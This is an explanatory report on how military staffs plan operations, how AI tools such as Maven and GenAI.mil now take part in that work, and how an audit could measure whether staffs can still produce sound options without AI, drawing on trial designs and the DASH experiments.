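# Testing whether military staffs can still plan without AI

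## How staffs produce options, and why their ability to do so without AI might be tested

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, prepare plans and coordinate their execution for a commander. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues that staffs exist because no commander can absorb the changing intelligence, the state of the friendly forces, the terrain and the supply situation while new decisions keep arriving. Armies therefore divide the work among sections. One section tracks the enemy, another tracks fuel and ammunition, and each gives the commander its judgement.

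US and NATO headquarters now give part of this work to AI systems, which summarise orders, draft plans and propose options. Taking these tools away for a day or two might show whether officers could still do the work on their own.

### From mission to order

The US Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process. The Department of the Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older manual, lists seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, comparison, approval and orders production. Other forces plan in much the same way. A handbook from CIMIC-COE, a NATO centre for civil-military cooperation, describes a standard process for allied units up to the size of a corps (a group of divisions).

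Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a force of a few thousand soldiers in several battalions, to hold a river bridge until the rest of the division has crossed. The enemy can reach the bridge in 72 hours. Under an Army rule, a headquarters uses no more than a third of the available time for its own plan and leaves the rest to its subordinate units, which have to plan too. So the brigade staff has 24 hours to plan.

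During *receipt of mission*, the staff collects maps, the division's order and any available intelligence. Each section updates its running estimate, a continuously revised account of its own field. The executive officer, who runs the staff, divides up the 24 hours, and the commander gives initial guidance. The staff then sends the battalions a short warning order with the type of operation, the place and the timeline, so they can start moving before a plan exists.

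*Mission analysis.* The staff now works out what the division needs. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, breaks this step into 18 smaller ones. The division's order specifies one task, to hold the bridge, which implies others, such as keeping the approach roads clear and stopping enemy divers or drones from destroying the span. The staff also identifies constraints (the brigade may not blow up the bridge itself) and assumptions (the river is too high to ford). Intelligence officers study the ground, the weather and the enemy's likely approach. The staff ends the step by stating the mission and setting the criteria for judging options, before it has developed any.

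*Course of action development.* A course of action is one possible way of carrying out the mission, worked out in enough detail to be compared with others. The brigade could put two battalions on the far bank to keep enemy artillery out of range of the bridge. It could defend from the near bank and hold back a strong reserve. Or it could ambush the enemy ten kilometres down the road and then withdraw to the river. These three form the option set, which is all the courses of action a staff puts before its commander for one decision.

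In *course of action analysis*, which soldiers call wargaming, officers fight out each course of action on the map, move by move, with one of them playing the enemy. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists refined staff estimates, "branches" (variations in case something goes wrong) and "sequels" (what to do next) among the results. While wargaming, the brigade's staff might notice for the first time that a far-bank defence needs ammunition trucks to drive east over the same bridge that the division is crossing westward.

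*Comparison, approval and the order.* The staff compares the remaining courses of action against the criteria and recommends one. The commander approves it, changes it or sends the staff back to work. The staff then writes the operations order, which sets out every battalion's task, boundaries, timings and supplies.

Staffs under pressure tend to run the planning steps together. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a US Army paper on division headquarters, reports that staffs in large exercises often try to develop and wargame courses of action in a single meeting. Harrell objects that a wargame needs a finished course of action to work on. Harrell estimates that a properly manned planning cell in a division needs about two days to go through all the steps, and considers it unrealistic to do so every day, especially with several courses of action. A headquarters would understandably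 want help with group work that is this slow and takes this much skill.

### Where AI now does the work

The most detailed public account of AI in this process comes from three captains of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Their brigade took AI tools to an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and produced three complete operations orders in roughly 23 hours each. At receipt of mission, a tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and the staff sent out its warning order within an hour. A second tool drafted the mission analysis. Later the lead planner talked through the scheme at a map for twenty minutes. Thirty minutes after that, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the correct format. The executive officer also used a tool to generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what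 would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

Course of action development stayed with the planner, the commander and the operations officer, who built the concepts by hand at the map. The captains call this the most important finding of the rotation. They are describing their own unit and had no brigade working without AI to compare it with, so their view that 23 hours beats what most staffs manage is an experienced guess. A human-only option set is one produced with no AI help at any stage, including data preparation and problem framing. By that standard the Fort Polk brigade produced none, because its officers worked from a mission analysis that AI had drafted.

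Three larger systems show how far such help has spread. Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the most important for combat operations. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Maven merges drone video, satellite images and other feeds (179 sources in one regional command in 2024) into one map, marks possible targets, and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. Its language models answer questions about documents, and a former technology chief of the programme says they can help analysts develop courses of action.

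The phrase "course of action" covers plans of very different sizes. In remarks reported by DefenseScoop (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how Maven moves from target to course of action to strike. The course of action in that case was a choice of weapon for a target. A plan to hold a bridge for three days is also a course of action, but a much larger one. Palantir lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning" among Maven's basic functions, so the tool is not limited to single strikes.

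Use of Maven is growing fast. By March 2026 every US regional command used it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). A senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, 2026). Since 1 October the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its licence covers (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

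The same growth makes Maven harder to do without. Stanley says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A staff that loses Maven may no longer have the programs it used before.

GenAI.mil is a more ordinary tool that gives the department's soldiers and civilians access to commercial chatbots in a secure setting. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and at the end of August 2026 the department announced military versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, but most of them are not planners, so the figure is weak evidence of how staffs plan. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes the ChatGPT version as a tool for unclassified, document-heavy work, including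 planning and logistics. In the river example, it might summarise a long supply manual or draft a movement table for a peacetime rehearsal.

Agent Network comes closest to automating the production of options. The Department of War's June 2026 press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and use what they find to give commanders options "within seconds". The system does not select or strike targets on its own, and the department promises that commanders will remain in charge of every decision. How well it works is unclear. Agent Network is one of the department's seven priority AI projects. In August, Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) noted that the department had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations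 of those projects and had not commented on their status.

### Three situations in which the tool is gone

*The enemy cuts the network.* The tools at Fort Polk ran on commercial cloud services in a connected, unclassified setting without jamming. The captains doubt that such tools would survive in combat, and they advise brigades to assume that connections will fail and to rehearse planning without them. An army that had cut its staffs because of AI would have fewer people to do the planning when the tools failed. Richards and Arrington favour smaller staffs with AI support, but they also warn that spare people help a headquarters survive a severed link or the loss of a section chief.

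*The supplier or the government withdraws the tool.* In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove Claude, the Anthropic model behind Maven's language tools, after a contract dispute. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department then expanded its list of AI suppliers for the most highly classified networks from one to eight. That lowers the risk of losing every language model at once, but it does less to protect Maven as a whole, which still depends on Palantir to integrate its parts.

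*The commander no longer trusts the output.* The screens still work, but the commander will not act on what they show. At Fort Polk the section chiefs caught several kinds of error in the polished prose: wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (map lines that mark stages of an advance), invented control measures, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Kane and Chaudhry expect more distrust of this kind because the Pentagon requires new models to enter service within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to learn how each one fails. In their view, operators bypass systems they do not trust.

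Distrust is the situation that bears most directly on human control of military AI. At hour 16 of 24 in the bridge example, the staff has a machine-drafted plan to defend from the near bank, and the intelligence officer discovers that it relies on a ford that does not exist. The staff could correct that one error, but the commander now wonders what else is wrong, and whether the whole idea of defending from the near bank came from the same bad reading of the river. If the staff can build one sound course of action by hand in the remaining eight hours, the commander can reject the machine's plan. If it needs twenty hours, rejecting the plan means that the battalions get their orders too late to prepare, and the commander will probably sign it despite having the same formal authority to reject it.

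Checking an AI's plan has a similar limit. An officer with a map can see that the plan relies on a ford that does not exist, but will find it much harder to notice a good option that the AI never proposed. The surest way to find such an option is to have someone work on the problem separately.

A commander could ask a second AI model for another plan, which is a realistic fallback with eight suppliers. It helps if the two models fail in different ways. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, worry that they will not, because systems with a common design may miss the same surprise or be misled by the same deception. A second model would also not help if the fault were in the data that both models use.

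Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. A commander who never doubts the machine will never ask for a plan made without it, so a staff's ability to plan by hand is necessary for this kind of control but not sufficient.

### Audit and training

Unaided capacity is how well and how fast a staff can plan without its AI tools. The captains' advice to rehearse without the tools is about training, which aims to improve this skill, whereas an audit aims to measure it. Both might put the same officers in a tent with paper maps, but they should be run differently. If the staff misreads the division's order in the second hour, a trainer should stop the clock and explain the mistake, while an auditor should record it and let the staff continue, even though a bad plan will result.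 Studying for a week beforehand is a useful part of training, but it is a problem for an audit because an enemy who cuts the network will not give a week's warning.

A staff that plans poorly without AI during an audit may do so for reasons unrelated to the tool. Many staffs planned badly before these tools existed. The Center for Army Lessons Learned wrote in 2015 that observers had seen units lose much of their ability to plan in detail over the previous decade. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, describes battalion staffs full of lieutenants and junior captains with little planning experience, led by officers who have seldom taught the process to anyone. Poor planning is a problem for the commander in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause.

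Scott describes units that paste extracts from Army manuals into an enormous planning guide and issue it just before they go to a combat training centre, without ever having practised what is in it. They know the date in advance and prepare for it. This habit matters even more for an audit of planning without AI. A staff that expected one could dig out the paper maps, drill the seven steps for a fortnight, perform well, and then go back to the software. Such an audit might reveal only how well the staff had prepared for it, rather than its unaided capacity.

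## What an audit should measure

### Which skills to test

An audit of a day or two is too short to test everything, so someone has to decide beforehand which skills matter. Headquarters do a lot of work that few officers would miss, such as the slow job of turning a spoken plan into a correctly formatted order. A brigade whose officers had grown clumsy at that could still fight, but it would be in real trouble if they could no longer work out what the division's order required of them.

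Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, proposes that the US Army draw a "competence line". Commanders would sort tasks into those that should move to machines, those that soldiers and machines should do together, and those that soldiers must still be able to do alone. They would then train and assess soldiers accordingly. If commanders write this list before an audit, they cannot excuse a bad result by deciding afterward that the failed task belonged to machines.

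A planning staff might have AI format orders, summarise manuals and produce movement tables. Officers and software could wargame together, with the software tracking fuel and distances. Officers would still do the mission analysis and develop courses of action themselves, because a commander who rejects a machine's plan needs staff who can do both. The Fort Polk brigade instead let AI draft its mission analysis. That is risky because, as the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns, early errors cause more problems as planning continues. A planner who starts from a summary that omits a task, for example, may develop three good plans for the wrong mission.

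Auditors also have to decide what the staff may still use. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing whether people who check facts with AI can later do so without it. Trattner wants testers to declare which non-AI resources remain available, because tests with and without sources measure different abilities. Similarly, a staff with spreadsheets, a digital map and last year's orders on a shared drive has a much easier task than a staff with paper and pencils. Either test is reasonable, but the results are not comparable. If the aim is a set of options developed only by humans, the auditors should give the staff the division's order and the raw intelligence reports, with no machine-made summaries.

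### Time

An audit should measure how many hours the staff takes, after receiving its mission, to produce a first usable option and then a full set of options. If a staff has eight hours left and needs seven for one usable option and fifteen for a full set, it can replace the AI's plan but cannot offer the commander a choice.

An option should count as "usable" only if it passes the quality tests described below. Otherwise, a staff could get a fast time by drawing a rough arrow on a map. Auditors can collect drafts every hour and have the scorers decide afterwards which draft passed first. If none of a staff's drafts pass in that time, auditors should record its time as "not within 24 hours" and keep it in the results, because leaving out the slowest staffs would make the average look better than it is.

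There is no good official standard for these times. Harrell's two-day estimate covers the whole process in a division, so it gives only a rough ceiling for developing options in a brigade. Harrell also describes divisions whose plans go straight from development to targeting, with no wargame. A fast staff may have skipped a step, so the auditors should log which steps it took.

How a staff organises itself also affects its speed. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a 2020 reference guide for staffs, describes two ways of producing several courses of action. Separate teams can each develop one, which is quicker, but the teams differ in expertise and do not know what the others are doing. Or the entire staff can work on each in turn, which takes longer. Under the guide, commanders can also set the number of options, request specific ones and rule out others. One staff might therefore finish early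 because its commander asked for less. To prevent this, auditors could give every staff the same written guidance and ask for the same number of options.

### Quality of each option

US Army staffs already test individual courses of action against five screening criteria, and the Army's guide allows leaders to reject an option on these alone. The failures in the table are invented, and all concern the brigade that has to hold the bridge.

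| Criterion | Question | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Can the unit do it with the resources it has? | The far-bank defence needs forty truckloads of ammunition a day, and the crowded bridge has room for ten. |
| Acceptable | Is it worth the cost or risk? | The brigade keeps the bridge but expects to lose most of two battalions, when a cheaper defence would do. |
| Suitable | Does it solve the problem, and is it legal and ethical? | The brigade ambushes the enemy and then withdraws past the river, leaving the bridge undefended. |
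| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other options? | Two near-bank defences differ only in which battalion takes the left. |
| Complete | Does it cover the critical parts of the problem from start to finish? | The plan puts two battalions on the far bank and has no scheme for bringing them back. |

Even experienced officers can easily miss gaps in a plan. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls watching an airborne infantry battalion rehearse a night attack in Germany. The plan sent four companies along the same route to the objective. At the end of the rehearsal, a company commander asked which company would go first, and the senior officers realised they had never decided.

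Scorers need to agree on the exact wording of the criteria. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* defines a suitable option as one that accomplishes the task and purpose, and does not mention law or ethics. Its feasibility criterion covers time and space as well as resources. A plan that requires a battalion to march sixty kilometres overnight clearly fails the Marine feasibility criterion, but an Army scorer might argue about whether time is a resource.

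These criteria only set a minimum. A training module from Marine Corps University adds the commander's own criteria, such as speed, risk or a limit on casualties. The U.S. Army wants such criteria to be measurable and gives "mass" as an example. The number of tanks attacking at the decisive point is a good measure of mass, while the number of platoons is a bad one because it doesn't specify when and where the platoons fight or whether support units count. For the bridge, a commander might choose to measure how many hours the plan keeps enemy artillery out of range, with 60 hours as the benchmark and more being better.

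A benchmark is especially useful in an audit because comparing a staff's options with one another shows which is best, but not whether any of them is good. A fixed benchmark lets auditors compare a staff tested in March with another tested in September. The Army guide also recommends choosing the criteria before analysing the options, which removes one source of bias.

Auditors would do better to report time, the quality of each option and the quality of the set separately than to combine them into a single weighted score. Separate results let a reader see when a staff has improved one at the expense of another. Weighting is also easy to get wrong. In 2016 the Army had to correct errors in its own instructions for weighting criteria, in a change to the U.S. Army's *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014). And people who want to look good may be tempted to exaggerate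 a single number. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recounts how units in Vietnam exaggerated the body count to please their superiors. Only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure of success.

All of this judges a plan on paper. The Army guide says the measure of a good plan is whether it helps people act effectively when something unforeseen happens, and a checklist will not measure that. The auditors could partly test it by announcing at hour 20 that the main approach road has flooded, and timing how long the staff takes to adapt its plan.

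### Quality of the option set

A commander needs a real choice, so auditors should also score the set of options as a whole. The simplest measure is the number of options that pass all five criteria. They should report this number alongside the percentage that pass, since a staff that produces only one option has a pass rate of 100 per cent if that option is sound.

The next question is how far the passing options differ. Scorers could list ten features of a defence, such as where the main force stands, how large the reserve is and when the fighting starts. The distance between two options is then the share of features on which they differ, from 0 for identical plans to 1 for plans with nothing in common. For a set of *n* options, the average pairwise distance is

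*D* = (sum of the distances between all pairs) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2),

where the divisor is the number of pairs. Say the far-bank and near-bank defences differ on six features out of ten, the far-bank defence and the ambush on seven, and the near-bank defence and the ambush on five. The distances are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, and *D* is 0.6. A set made up of the near-bank defence and two slight variations on it might have distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, for a *D* of about 0.13.

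*D* is also 0.6 when two plans are identical and the third is very different, with distances of 0, 0.9 and 0.9. Auditors should therefore report the smallest distance as well as the average. They should also leave out options that failed the screening, because a ridiculous plan is usually very different from a sensible one and would raise the score.

Finally, the set should cover what the enemy might do. The Army guide lists the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action among the subjects of a commander's planning guidance. At the bridge, the enemy will most likely drive an armoured column down the main road. The most dangerous action might be to cross by boat at night a few kilometres upstream, then attack the bridge from behind. Three very different plans that all defend only against an attack by road would leave the brigade unprepared for the boats. One flexible plan could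 deal with both, and the Army guide favours flexible plans over ones that suit a single set of circumstances. The auditors should write their own list of enemy actions before the test begins, because a staff that never thought of the boats would get full marks for coverage if it were judged against its own list.

A staff can do well on all these measures without giving the commander a real choice. Suppose a planner has already settled on the near-bank defence but needs three options for the briefing. The planner adds a far-bank defence with too small a reserve and an ambush in mediocre terrain. Both are possible with the forces available, would arguably solve the problem with tolerable losses, have every paragraph filled in, and are clearly different from the near-bank defence. The set passes all fifteen checks and has a respectable *D*, but only one of the plans is worth choosing.

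An option added as padding can pass the checklist, which sets a low bar and has no question about whether a competent commander would ever pick it. Auditors should ask that question. Several experienced officers could grade each option out of ten, and the auditors could report the grades of the best two. An 8 followed by a 3 suggests padding, but it could also mean that the problem has only one good solution. Giving the same problem to several staffs helps to distinguish these cases. If other staffs found a second option worth a 7, there was a good alternative that this staff missed.

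### Who scores, and how

Scorers should be blind to which staff wrote a plan and whether it had AI help, because knowing that AI was used may lead them to mark the plan up or down. Removing the names is not enough, because machine-drafted prose is often recognisable. A clerk should put every plan into the same short template without correcting mistakes like those found at Fort Polk. After scoring, the scorers can guess which plans had AI help. If half the plans did and the scorers are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

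The scorers should come from outside the tested unit's chain of command, and at least two of them should score each plan without conferring. Their raw rate of agreement can overstate their consistency, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two scorers each pass 80 per cent of the plans and agree on 80 per cent of them. If they had passed plans at random at that rate, they would still have agreed about 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for joint passes, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for joint failures). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is weak for a test on which careers might depend. Auditors should calculate kappa separately for each criterion, because scorers will probably agree more about whether trucks fit on a bridge than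 about whether a risk is worth taking. A low figure shows which criterion needs a better definition.

The choice of scenario can also distort the results. If every staff defends a bridge with AI and then an airfield without it, a drop in quality may only mean that the airfield is harder to defend. Trattner recommends fresh problems for each phase and, where possible, rotating matched sets of problems between groups. Half the staffs could defend the bridge with AI and the airfield without it, and the other half could do the reverse.

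### Separating lost skill from the loss of the tool

These measures can establish how well a staff plans without AI, but not why it plans badly, if it does. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, a 2026 paper by Wang and Baiocchi of Stanford, precisely defines the part of poor performance that is due to earlier use of the tool. The paper is mainly about doctors, but the idea also applies to military staffs.

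Their skilling effect compares two histories of the same people. In one history, they work with the tool at every point before time *t* and lose it at *t*. In the other, they never have the tool at all. If *Y* is the quality of the result at time *t*, then

skilling effect at *t* = mean *Y* (aided before *t*, unaided at *t*) − mean *Y* (unaided throughout).

Both halves of the formula measure unaided work, so the result excludes whatever the tool contributes on the day. A negative value means that people who used the tool now do worse without it than if they had never used it, and a positive value means that they learned something from it. "Lost" skill includes skill that people never gained. A lieutenant who has planned with AI since the first day in the job has no earlier skill to lose, but the skilling effect is still negative if a lieutenant who learned by hand would now plan better without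 AI.

Suppose, for example, that 84 per cent of the options from staffs who regularly use AI meet the screening criteria. When an exercise controller switches the AI off, the share falls to 50 per cent. Among comparable staffs who have never had AI, it is 60 per cent.

The drop at switch-off is 84 − 50 = 34 points. Of these, 84 − 60 = 24 are what the tool adds compared with never having had it, which Wang and Baiocchi call the global effect. The skilling effect is 50 − 60 = −10, so the other 10 points are lost skill. Reporting all 34 points as lost planning ability would overstate the loss more than threefold. Trattner calls the 34-point gap "Tool-Removal Cost" and warns that, despite the name, it does not measure lost skill.

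A single switch-off exercise produces only two of the three numbers, 84 and 50. The third could be almost anything:

| Pass rate of staffs that never had AI (invented) | What the tool adds | Skilling effect | Drop at switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44 points | +10 | 34 points |
| 50% | 34 points | 0 | 34 points |
| 60% | 24 points | −10 | 34 points |
| 70% | 14 points | −20 | 34 points |

The remedy depends on the missing number, the skilling effect. If it is zero, the staff was always this weak and needs ordinary training in planning. If it is −20, the way the staff uses AI is part of the problem, and more hours of planning by hand should help.

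The 50 per cent figure may be too pessimistic as a measure of skill. A staff that has just lost its AI may also have lost its usual way of sharing maps and dividing up the work, while staffs that never had AI would still have the older programs that Maven replaced. Unless both groups get the same non-AI resources, some of the 10 points attributed to lost skill will be due to missing software.

### A trial that could measure it

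Nobody can observe the same staff with both histories. Wang and Baiocchi address this with a trial they call a stepped double wedge. In their illustration, 20 people each make one decision at each of five successive points, following randomly assigned schedules. Some have the tool throughout, and some never have it. Others start without it, receive it at the second, third, fourth or fifth point, and keep it. The rest start with it and lose it at one of those four points.

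The researchers estimate the skilling effect at the fourth point by comparing people who have just lost the tool with everyone who has not had it, whether they never will or are due to start at the fifth point. Both groups are working unaided at the same time, so any improvement from practice or increase in the difficulty of the cases affects both alike. A before-and-after comparison of one staff could mix those changes with the skilling effect.

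The staggered starts also show whether a tool's benefit grows or fades with use, which a military buyer would want to know. Wang and Baiocchi split the global effect into an immediate effect, on the first occasion with the tool, and a habituation effect, the change that comes from repeated use. If staffs new to AI passed with 90 per cent of their options in the invented example, the immediate effect would be a gain of 30 points and the habituation effect a loss of 6. A one-week pilot project would measure only the immediate effect.

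Researchers rarely look for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They describe the evidence on whether AI erodes skill as nascent.

Their design would be hard to transfer to a headquarters because it assumes separate decisions, each with a single recommendation from the algorithm, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. A staff makes hundreds of connected choices in a day, and an early mistake in reading the division's order damages everything that follows. Auditors could limit this problem by running a second test in which every staff starts from the same correct mission analysis. They would then know whether a staff that failed the full test is bad at building courses of action or only at reading orders.

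The algorithm must also stay the same for the whole trial. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that large language models do not fit this requirement, because they produce long text that depends on the user's prompts, and they adapt to the user during use. The Pentagon also requires new models to enter service within 30 days of release, so a staff with "AI help" in March and one with "AI help" in September may have used quite different tools.

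The trial design also requires that one participant's use of the tool not affect another's decisions, but staff officers work in the same tent and talk all day. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole groups when participants influence one another. In a military trial, each group would have to be an entire staff. That is sensible, but it turns a brigade headquarters of dozens of officers into a single data point, and officers could still move to another unit halfway through and take their habits with them.

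Wang and Baiocchi also assume that people's decisions depend only on whether they have or have had the tool, not on whether they are going to lose it. This assumption is especially awkward for an audit, since a staff that expects one and drills by hand to prepare would break it. A no-notice test, in which the staff do not learn the date or content until it begins, would avoid this problem, but commanders would find it disruptive.

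Sample size is also a problem, because an army has only dozens of brigades and most of them are busy. With the invented pass rates of 50 and 60 per cent, each group would need about 200 options for the 10-point difference to be twice its standard error. That is roughly 65 staffs per group if each produces three options, and a trial of that size would still miss the difference about half the time. The true number of staffs needed would be higher, because one staff's three options tend to be good or bad together. Graded scores would reduce it somewhat, because they carry more information than a pass or a fail.

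### Finding a baseline

The 60 per cent, the score of comparable staffs that have never had AI, is the hardest number to obtain because such staffs are disappearing as Maven and GenAI.mil spread. According to *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, a study by the Washington think tank SCSP, existing AI tools affect all 131 of the officer specialties it examined, and could heavily affect up to 64 per cent of the daily workload in some of them. These figures describe what the tools could do, and actual use may be lower. Still, even a headquarters without a chatbot is unlikely to provide a control group of planners who never use one.

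Old exercise records are one substitute, but they come from different scenarios and scorers, and from staffs that may have been short of people or experience in ways nobody recorded. Another is to use units that receive the tools late, but armies do not hand out new equipment at random. If the best-trained brigades get it first, the late units will be weaker to begin with, and the comparison will understate the loss of skill.

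An army could also take AI away from some staffs for six months and use them as the baseline. These staffs would differ from staffs that never had AI, because their officers would remember some of what they had learned from it and might have lost some of the skills it had replaced. The comparison would still have a practical use, because it would show whether regular planning by hand restores unaided capacity. Trattner's protocol includes a similar group, which practises the same task without AI, and another that gets no extra practice. Trattner uses made-up numbers to show why both are useful. People who practised with AI might later score 70 per cent unaided, the same as people who practised without it, while people with no extra practice score 60. Practice with AI would then have improved unaided performance by as much as practice without it.

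The cheapest trial for planning staffs would keep AI in daily use everywhere and randomly choose some staffs to also plan one operation a month without it. After six months, all the staffs would work on the same unfamiliar problem without AI. The organisers should decide beforehand how large a difference between the two groups would matter, say five points. Trattner notes that a statistically insignificant difference does not show that two groups are equally good. With so few staffs, an inconclusive result is quite likely.

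An army gets another chance to measure a true baseline whenever it introduces a new kind of tool. For instance, staffs that do not yet have Agent Network could take an unaided planning test now, and the army could draw lots to decide which of them receive it first. This would show how Agent Network affects officers' ability to plan unaided, though not what they could do before chatbots.

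## Timed comparisons of planning with and without AI

The best-known score for people planning without AI comes from DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment in late 2025. The AI tools produced options in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable. The people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable. Richards and Arrington open their case for smaller staffs with these figures. The comparison is less direct than it seems, although the figures look like the unaided baseline that an audit needs.

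### The DASH 3 experiment

The Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of experiments, typically two weeks long, at an Air Force battle laboratory in Las Vegas. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the official account of the third, in which six companies and one team from the laboratory tested tools with American, Canadian and British operators. The organisers rotated junior and senior operators through the event, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*.

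Their task was to generate "battle courses of action". For example, a bomber might reach its target by several routes, each with its own risks and its own need for support such as refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber operations and attacks on air defences. A battle course of action puts all of this into a workable sequence. Other problems involved moving aircraft to new bases or dealing with jamming. The task involves more than choosing a weapon for a target, but much less than planning a brigade's three-day defence of a bridge.

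An option passed if it was "viable and tactically valid", which Richards and Arrington explain as meaning that it could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. This standard is close to the Army's test of feasibility. It doesn't cover whether the options differ from one another or whether they are worth the likely losses.

A 48 per cent pass rate would be a serious problem for a commander. If a crew presents three options, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, then about one time in seven none of them will be viable (0.52³ ≈ 0.14).

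The operators who used the tools were less impressed than one might expect from the 97 per cent figure. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant, told Henley that some of the machine's options were "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not finished. Nguyen was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more over the two weeks.

### Problems with the comparison

The Air Force compared the best AI tool with typical human crews. Picking the best tool after seeing the results exaggerates how good it is, because the top scorer is usually lucky as well as capable. If all seven tools had a true pass rate of 85 per cent and each produced 20 options, the top score would still average about 95 per cent by chance. A fairer comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best tool against the best crew.

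Richards and Arrington report that the best tool's vendor had standardised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software received the problem. If people did that work by hand, the reported time of "under a minute" excludes part of the work. A brigade staff has to start from the division's order as it arrives, including any mistakes. The organisers could either have counted the preparation time or given the human crews the same clean data.

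The simulation could not model weather, so the people running the event announced its effects themselves, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, told Henley that weather was not a primary focus, but SIGNAL Media describes it as a key one. Bad weather was one of the things that had caused problems for the tools in the previous experiment.

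The official account does not give the number of options behind each percentage. If the human crews produced 25 options and 12 were viable, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 20 points either way, so their true rate could be anywhere from 28 to 68 per cent. With 250 options, the margin would shrink to about 6 points. Henley also does not explain who judged the options, whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine, or how often they agreed.

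It is also unclear whether the crews stopped at 19 minutes because they were satisfied with their options or because they ran out of time. If they were rushed, another hour, which a brigade staff usually has, might have raised the 48 per cent figure considerably.

None of these problems could plausibly reverse the result on speed, as long as the data are ready. The gap in quality is much less certain. The best tool probably beat the typical crew, but the published figures don't show whether the real difference is 49 points or 20.

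The experiment offers little detail on human planning because it was designed to test AI, with the crews serving as a baseline. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting Attack from 10 Minutes to 10 Seconds* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund says the designers wanted to find out whether AI was ready, whether companies had usable tools, and how good the AI was.

### Other DASH results

People fared better in DASH 2, a summer 2025 experiment in matching a weapon to a target. Developers watched crews work without machine help, built tools for them, and then compared human-only teams with teams that had the tools. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines took less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

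Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the work, gave different numbers in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the AI produced ten options in eight seconds, while human planners produced three in 16 minutes. That is about three times as many options, rather than 30 times as many, though the two accounts may describe different runs. Claude added that not all of the AI's options were viable. One kind of error was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor when the sky was cloudy.

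Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, an officer would need five hours to read the solutions to a single problem. So past a certain point, more solutions give a commander more choice only if something reliable sorts them first.

It is unclear why people and software performed about equally in DASH 2 but were 49 points apart in DASH 3. The later task had more interacting parts, which may have hurt people more than software. The tools may also have improved. The department notes that one change to one algorithm in DASH 2 would have raised its valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. The DASH 2 description "on par" also seems to cover the software in general, while the 97 per cent in DASH 3 is for one tool. The human score depends heavily on the task, so it does not show that a brigade staff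 would also fail with half its options.

The experiments continued in 2026, but the published results are even more limited. The first experiment, MASH, linked tools for deciding what could be done about a target, then choosing the means, then building the full course of action. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. Since then the team had practised, and the developers had been changing the software in response to complaints, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

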